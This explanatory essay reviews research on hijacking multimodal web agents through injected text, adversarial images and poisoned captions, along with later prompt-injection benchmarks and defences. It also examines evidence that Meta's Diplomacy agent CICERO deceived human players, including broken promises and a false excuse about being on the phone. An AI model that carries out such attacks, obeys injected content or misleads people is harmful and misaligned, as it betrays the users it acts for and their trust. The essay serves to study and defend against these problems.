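The team wrote 200 tasks on VisualWebArena's copied sites. Each combines a normal user's request with a goal for the attacker and a program that checks whether the agent carried out that goal. Some of the attacker's goals are to make the agent misjudge an item's colour, price or other properties. Others are to make it act, for example by putting the item in the cart or leaving a comment. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wants. The study uses three kinds of attack:

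- Prompt injection places text in a page so that the agent follows it as an instruction.
- The captioner attack alters an image to mislead a captioner, a model that turns images into text for the policy model, when the attacker has his own copy of that captioner.
- The CLIP attack uses public image models to alter an image, in the hope that the change will also mislead a model the attacker can't inspect.

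With GPT-4o as the policy model, the results were:

| What the attacker changes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Text | 40% |
| One image, where the agent uses a captioner the attacker has a copy of | 31% |
| One image, where GPT-4o writes its own captions | 19% |
| One image, where the agent uses no captions | 10% |

The study's headline figure of 67% is for GPT-4V, an older model. The corresponding figure for GPT-4o is the 31% in the table. Captions usually help agents complete tasks, but they also raised the attack success rate from 10% to 31%. Injected text often overrode what the agent could see, even though every user request required looking at the page's images.

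The attack's low success rate against agents without captions may depend on page layout. The attacker's image takes up less than 5% of the screenshot, and the text around it describes the original item. In a separate simulation, Wu and colleagues made the image larger relative to the page and removed that text, and the success rate rose from 13% to 55%. They suggest agents on phones may be more vulnerable for this reason.

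### Following an attack through the agent

To find out which parts of an agent let an attack through, the team drew each agent as a graph. The components are points, and arrows show what one component passes to another. Every arrow *e* has a weight:

$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}\left[\text{AdvIn}(c)\right]$$

Here *c* is one output that passes along the arrow, such as a caption or an action, and *p_e* is the distribution of those outputs. AdvIn(*c*) is 1 if the output could lead to the attacker's goal without any further attack, and 0 otherwise. The weight is therefore the share of outputs that pass the attack on.

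In the study's example, 80% of the captions contain instructions to pursue the attacker's goal, so the arrow from the captioner has a weight of 0.8. The policy model follows those instructions half the time, so the arrow that carries its actions has a weight of 0.4. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 shows how much of the attack the policy model stops. The weight of 0.8 doesn't depend on the policy model, so researchers can reuse it when they change the later parts of the agent.

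In the real captioner attack, 92% of the captions carried the attacker's message. GPT-4o acted on about a third of those, so the attacker achieved his goal in 31% of the tasks.

Wu and colleagues then added components to this agent. One version used tree search with a value function. Another used an evaluator, a model that judges a finished attempt and can ask the agent to try again, with written advice. The team gave each component either accurate captions or the attacker's:

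| Which components receive the attacker's captions | With a value function | With an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model only | 26% | 25% |
| Policy model and the added component | 38% | 36% |
| Added component only | 8% | 8% |

Without either component, the rate was 31%. Adding one therefore made the agent safer only when the attacker couldn't reach that component. A misled value function gives high scores to the attacker's preferred actions, and search provides more of these to pick from because it considers actions that the policy model would rarely choose. A misled evaluator accepts more of the hijacked attempts, rejects some good ones, and writes advice that steers the agent towards the attacker's goal.

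Five percentage points on 200 tasks is only ten tasks, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Their direction is more convincing because it was the same for two quite different components. The search in this test was small, with three possible actions and one step of lookahead, so the study doesn't show whether the larger search of Koh and colleagues would be more vulnerable.

### What the attack rates assume

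The team chose only tasks that a GPT-4V agent had already solved without an attack. This makes sense, because an agent that can't use a shopping cart can't add the attacker's product to one. But it means the rates don't describe agents on tasks they would usually fail. Across the models and set-ups in the study, agents that were better at normal tasks were generally easier to hijack, although GPT-4o did well on normal tasks and was relatively hard to hijack.

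Each task also started on a page where the attack was visible, so the rates apply only when an agent is exposed to an attack. The risk to a user depends on how often her agent comes across an attacker's content. If that happened in one task out of 50, a 31% rate would mean a hijacking in about 0.6% of tasks. The true frequency is unknown, and attackers can raise it by posting many listings or getting them to the top of the search results.

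The team selected the injected text for its effect on GPT-4V, which may have made GPT-4o look safer than it was. An attacker who tuned the text to GPT-4o might have exceeded 40%.

### The defences in the study

Wu and colleagues tested several defences against the captioner attack on GPT-4o. Telling the model to trust images over text and ignore suspicious instructions didn't help, and neither did telling it to stop if it noticed a conflict between image and text or a suspicious instruction. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the page's text before using it only lowered the attack's success rate from 31% to 27.5%.

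A consistency check worked much better. GPT-4o described each image separately, and its description replaced the captioner's when the two disagreed. This brought the attack's success rate close to zero, but each image needs its own call to the model, and 70% of the pages had more than ten images. An attacker could also target GPT-4o's descriptions. The team had already found that the CLIP attack corrupted 38% of them, so that attack could succeed at most 38% of the time against this defence. The rate may be much lower, since GPT-4o doesn't act on every bad description.

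The authors guess that GPT-4o did better than GPT-4V because OpenAI had trained it to prioritize instructions from developers and users over text from elsewhere. They didn't test this explanation, and the 31% rate shows that whatever OpenAI did was not enough.

### Prompt injection in late 2026

Newer models resist standard prompt injections much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's July 2026 system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety, lists prompt injection as the area of agent safety where Opus 5 improved most. A September review of the next card, *Claude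 Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports further progress.

These are good results, but with no successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate of attacks could still be about 2%, and the results apply only to attacks like the ones Anthropic tried. Anthropic points out that any web page, advertisement or embedded document can carry an attack, and that browser agents can take many kinds of harmful action. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

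The success rate also depends on where the agent works and how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. Wu and colleagues' rates don't account for repeated attempts like these.

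Many tests also give the attacker a goal that has little to do with the user's task, which makes the attack easier to recognise. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a paper from October, compared such fixed goals with goals close to what the user had asked for. If the user wants a hotel room, for example, an attacker might try to get the agent to book a different hotel. These are the success rates within three attempts on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use software tools:

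| Model | Fixed goal | Nearby goal, wrong result | Nearby goal, harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

The four models look almost equally safe against attacks with fixed goals, but GPT-5.6 Sol is more than four times as vulnerable as Opus 5 when the attacker only wants a wrong result close to the task. This matters especially for shopping agents, because a dishonest seller mostly wants a small change in what the agent buys. Like Wu and colleagues' figures, these rates count only cases where the agent reached the attacker's text.

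An attack can also harm the user without achieving its goal. In *INFUSE* (2026), another October benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's success on the users' own tasks fell from 77.5% to 62.6% under attack. The benchmark counted 19.6% of runs as compromised on average across its models, some of them old. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded only 3.2% of the time, but the paper warns against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit cut the model's runs short.

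*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in tests with false search results and loops of fake academic papers. Llama 3 entered the loops in only 5.6% of runs, but it hardly followed any references. The paper concludes that resisting false content and avoiding such loops are independent abilities. Its results support this only weakly, because among the other four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests and Qwen2.5 did worst. All five models were from 2024.

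Wu and colleagues' figures of 31% and 40% are therefore out of date as estimates for the best current models, at least for standard text attacks. Their finding that a model's safety depends on the system around it still holds, as the results for Opus 4.6 show. Untrusted content can still mislead any component that reads it, but the 2026 tests don't isolate value functions or evaluators, so they don't show how much attacking one would raise the risk today. AgentDojo delivers its attacks as text, so its low rates don't show whether a seller could still hijack an agent with a barely altered photograph.

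## The Diplomacy agent CICERO and the dispute over whether it deceived people

Players of the board game Diplomacy, like web agents, read text from people who may want to mislead them, but the players can also mislead each other. Seven players command the armies and fleets of the European powers before the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres, and anyone who captures 18 wins outright. Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, and their promises are not binding. Then they all reveal their moves at once. Units of equal strength block each other, so a player usually needs someone else's support to advance.

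Programs can master chess by playing against themselves, but this works badly in Diplomacy, because a program trained only against copies of itself may learn habits that human allies don't share. Meta's FAIR research group therefore trained its agent, CICERO, on human play as well. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how CICERO combined a planner, a language model and a set of filters. Its training data included 40,408 games from the site webDiplomacy, with 12.9 million messages.

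### How CICERO chose its moves and its words

The planner first predicts what the other players will do. It starts from a model that imitates human players, given the board and the conversation so far, and then shifts the prediction towards moves that would benefit the player in question. If the other players' moves are held fixed, the prediction is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

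Here *a* is a possible move, τ(*a*) is the probability that the imitation model gives it, and *Q*(*a*) is its value to the player. The number λ sets how closely the prediction keeps to human habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ally has promised support, and the imitation model gives an 80% chance that he keeps his word and a 20% chance that he attacks. Keeping his word is worth 0.3 to him and attacking is worth 0.5. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 23%. With λ at 0.1, it is 65%. CICERO discounts a promise when the other player would gain by breaking it, but it doesn't classify incoming messages as true or false.

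CICERO then picks the move with the most value for itself, plus a small bonus for moves that fit what it has said:

$$u(a) + 0.003 \log \tau(a)$$

If one move fits the conversation nine times as well as another, its advantage is only about 0.007. The conversation therefore affects what CICERO expects other players to do much more than it restricts CICERO's own moves.

The language model writes each message from an "intent", a list of moves for CICERO and the player it is writing to. For the current turn, CICERO's part of the list is the move it plans to make. For the other player, the software picks whichever move that player might plausibly make that helps CICERO most, and the message might propose it. The planner recalculates whenever CICERO sends or receives a message, and CICERO plays its latest plan at the end of the turn. Moves for later turns come from a model that imitates people,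 not from the planner.

To train the language model this way, the team needed to label millions of human messages with the moves they referred to. Players sometimes lie, so their actual moves were an unreliable guide. According to the paper's supplement, the team estimated which turns involved lying by calculating how likely a player was to receive a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" on the next turn. They removed the 5% of turns most likely to draw such a complaint before training the model that did the labelling.

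Finally, filters discard bad messages, much as reranking discards bad programs. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense. Another filter removes messages that don't match the intent, and another removes messages that would lower CICERO's expected result, for example by revealing an attack to its victim. Experts judged 93% of unfiltered messages written with intents to be consistent with CICERO's plan, compared with 83% of those written without intents. In a separate test, the intent filter caught 65% of the mismatches, so some messages that contradicted the intent still got through.

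### Results against people

CICERO played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each negotiation. It averaged a score of 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. Each game's scores add up to 100%, so an equal share would be 14.3%. CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and it won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

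The team didn't tell opponents during the games that one player was a program. According to the supplement, this was because some people in earlier experiments without conversation had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. The site had a general notice about AI research, and the team told the players afterwards.

The paper lists its authors alphabetically. Its statement of contributions names Fried as one of the 19 people who worked on the algorithms, code and experiments, and as one of those who wrote the paper, without further detail. The abstract of a talk by Fried (2023), *Using Language Strategically in Context*, describes CICERO as work "with the FAIR Diplomacy team" and mentions it alongside his research on pragmatics.

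### The case that CICERO deceived its opponents

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled the dialogue to make CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a co-author, said it was designed to "never intentionally backstab". Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the game transcripts in *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, and concluded that CICERO was "an expert liar".

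Park and colleagues' main example comes from a game in which CICERO played France. CICERO first agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then promised to help England against any invader there. Once England had accepted this assurance, CICERO told Germany that the attack could go ahead. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that CICERO hadn't just changed its mind, because it had already made the plan with Germany when it reassured England.

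The order of the messages is good evidence that the promise to England was false when CICERO sent it. A record of the moves CICERO was planning at that moment would be conclusive. If those moves included an attack on England, the message contradicted the plan and the filter missed it. If they didn't, the planner must have switched sides twice. That is possible, because it recalculates after every message, but it is a less natural reading. The promise may also have referred to a later turn. In that case the planner had never chosen the promised moves, and the team's method for keeping messages honest hardly applied.

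Other cases do look like changes of plan. Playing Austria, CICERO agreed not to attack Russia and later attacked. When the human player asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. Breaking the agreement doesn't show that CICERO was planning the attack when it made the agreement. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave them little control over how CICERO explained its actions, so its answer doesn't show why it attacked.

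One of CICERO's false statements had nothing to do with moves in the game. After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues say CICERO's goal was to win by building trust. A simpler explanation is that its language model learned to give such excuses from human players. The excuse was false in either case, and it could have helped convince the player that he was talking to a person.

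### Whether CICERO could intend to deceive

In a Reddit discussion in December 2022, the Meta team, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that CICERO sometimes doesn't follow through because "it may change its mind", but that it "does not intentionally lie". The team wrote this months before Park and colleagues published their survey, so it was not responding to the survey's examples.

The two sides also define deception differently. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This doesn't require an intention to deceive, so CICERO could meet their definition without intentionally lying in Meta's sense. They also argue that AI systems may have beliefs and goals, because many philosophers hold that anything has beliefs and goals if they are needed to explain its behaviour. But calling the deception "premeditated" goes beyond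 their definition, because it implies that CICERO planned it.

CICERO's design makes this partly testable without settling what a mind is. The planner picks moves, and no part of the system chooses a false statement while storing the true plan separately. In that limited sense the Meta team was right. However, the third filter favours messages that lead other players to act in ways that help CICERO. If two messages are equally compatible with its plan, the filter can reject the frank one and pass the one that leaves a future victim feeling safe. The system can therefore mislead people systematically even though no part of it is built to lie. A few selected exchanges can't show how often this happened.

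### Measuring lies and persuasion

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, collected the kind of data the dispute lacked. They ran 24 new games, each with two to four people and copies of CICERO in the other seats. The human players knew they would face a program. They entered their planned moves before negotiating and marked each message they sent or received as honest or a lie. The team also recorded CICERO's plans.

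Software translated the messages into moves. It counted a broken commitment when a player promised a move and didn't make it, and a successful persuasion when a player made a suggested move they hadn't originally planned.

| Measure | CICERO to people | People to CICERO | People to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged as broken commitments | 0.76% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |
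| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | not measured | 7.1% |

People suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although the software flagged fewer broken promises from CICERO than from people. Their suspicions are poor evidence, because they correctly identified only five lies in the 2,276 messages between people.

The software wasn't very accurate either. Only 51% of the messages it flagged were really broken commitments, so perhaps 27 of CICERO's 53 flagged messages to people broke a commitment, and it missed 29% of real cases. The comparison with people holds only if the software made similar mistakes on CICERO's messages and theirs. The software also checked only promises of specific moves, which CICERO's design ties most closely to its plans. It couldn't detect a false offer of alliance, which is closer to what Park and colleagues complained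 about. The human players marked 318 of their 7,395 messages as deliberate lies, about three times as many as the software flagged as broken commitments, so broken promises about moves are only a small part of deception in this game.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but conversation may have had little to do with it. In 180 further games between copies of CICERO, the team gave three copies in each game some ability to send messages and gave the other four none. The most useful kind of communication gained a copy 0.2 supply centres, and the margin of error included zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8. In *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (USC Viterbi School of Engineering, 2024), Jonathan May, one of the study's authors, calls what CICERO says over a game "garbage".

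This casts doubt on Park and colleagues' claim that repeated deception helped CICERO win. It doesn't disprove it, because copies of CICERO may respond to messages differently from people, and a single lie could still decide a particular game. The evidence best supports the modest conclusion that CICERO sent some false and misleading messages, kept its promises about specific moves at least as well as people did, and won mainly by planning well.

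### Which negotiating tactics go with success

Fried returned to Diplomacy as the last of four authors on a study of how people and language models negotiate. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages by eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring.

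The researchers used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to label the messages because labelling so many by hand would have taken too long. To check its labels, three of the researchers labelled 128 messages themselves. The model agreed with them moderately well, and better than paid online workers had. It was more reliable at labelling apologies and compliments than personal thoughts.

The team then labelled messages from about 4,000 games between people and compared them with the number of supply centres each player gained in a year. All eight tactics correlated with larger gains. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves, at 0.24, followed by rapport at 0.20. These correlations are weak, since even 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Models that used the tactics to predict success were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

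The tactics may not have caused the gains. A player who is doing well has more allies to talk to and more attacks to arrange. Players who sent more sentences also used more of every tactic, so the team adjusted for message length. The team also compared eventual winners and losers who held the same number of supply centres, and the winners still used the tactics more. A strong position is therefore less likely to explain all of the gains, but a skilled player might both talk more and plan better.

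In the second half of the study, three language models each wrote replies in 1,000 situations from the human games. Li and colleagues calculated how often each tactic appeared per sentence and measured how far each model's rates were from the human players'. Magistral, which has 24 billion parameters, came closest. A version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 differed most, particularly in discussing moves and sharing information. All three models offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than the human players did.

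The team then trained the models further on 18,420 human messages from periods when the sender had gained supply centres. This brought all of them closer to the human pattern, most clearly in rapport, compliments and apologies. But the models never played a game, so the study doesn't show that negotiating more like a person helps them win. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Duffy, Paech and colleagues, describes software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training, which would make this easier to test.

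The labels also don't record honesty, so a sincere reassurance and one sent just before an attack count as the same tactic. The team chose training messages by how much the sender gained, not by whether he kept his word. A model could therefore learn to give false reassurance from players who used it successfully.

### When two values clash

CICERO's designers decided how far honesty should limit the pursuit of victory and built that decision into the software. With a general language model, many such conflicts arise that its developers never settled individually. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConflictScope, a method for finding which value a model prioritizes when values conflict. Andy Liu led the work, and Fried was one of four joint senior authors.

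ConflictScope takes a researcher's list of values, picks two, and has a language model write a situation in which serving one means compromising the other. It then writes a message that a user might send in that situation, gives it to the model under test, and judges which value the reply supports. Repeating this for many pairs produces a ranking of the values. The team generated new test questions because existing collections contain few real conflicts.

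Suppose an adult wants help planning a dangerous solo winter climb. Respecting her autonomy means helping with the route, while avoiding harm means declining and urging her to hire a guide. A multiple-choice test describes the situation and asks the model to choose between these two actions. The open-ended test gives the model only the climber's request to answer.

The two formats gave different rankings. In open-ended replies, models moved away from protective values such as harmlessness and towards personal values such as the user's autonomy. A multiple-choice question tests which action a model endorses once the conflict has been pointed out. A real request usually doesn't point it out, and the model has been trained to help with requests, so it may start planning the route without weighing the danger. An open-ended reply can also combine help with a warning, and the judge must then decide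 which value it mostly serves. The difference in rankings doesn't show how much each explanation contributes, but it does mean a model's multiple-choice answers are a poor guide to what it will do for a user.

Liu and colleagues also put a detailed order of priorities in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. This brought the models' behaviour 14% closer to the intended ranking. The improvement is useful but moderate, so a developer who ranks safety above autonomy in the prompt still has to check how the model answers the climber.
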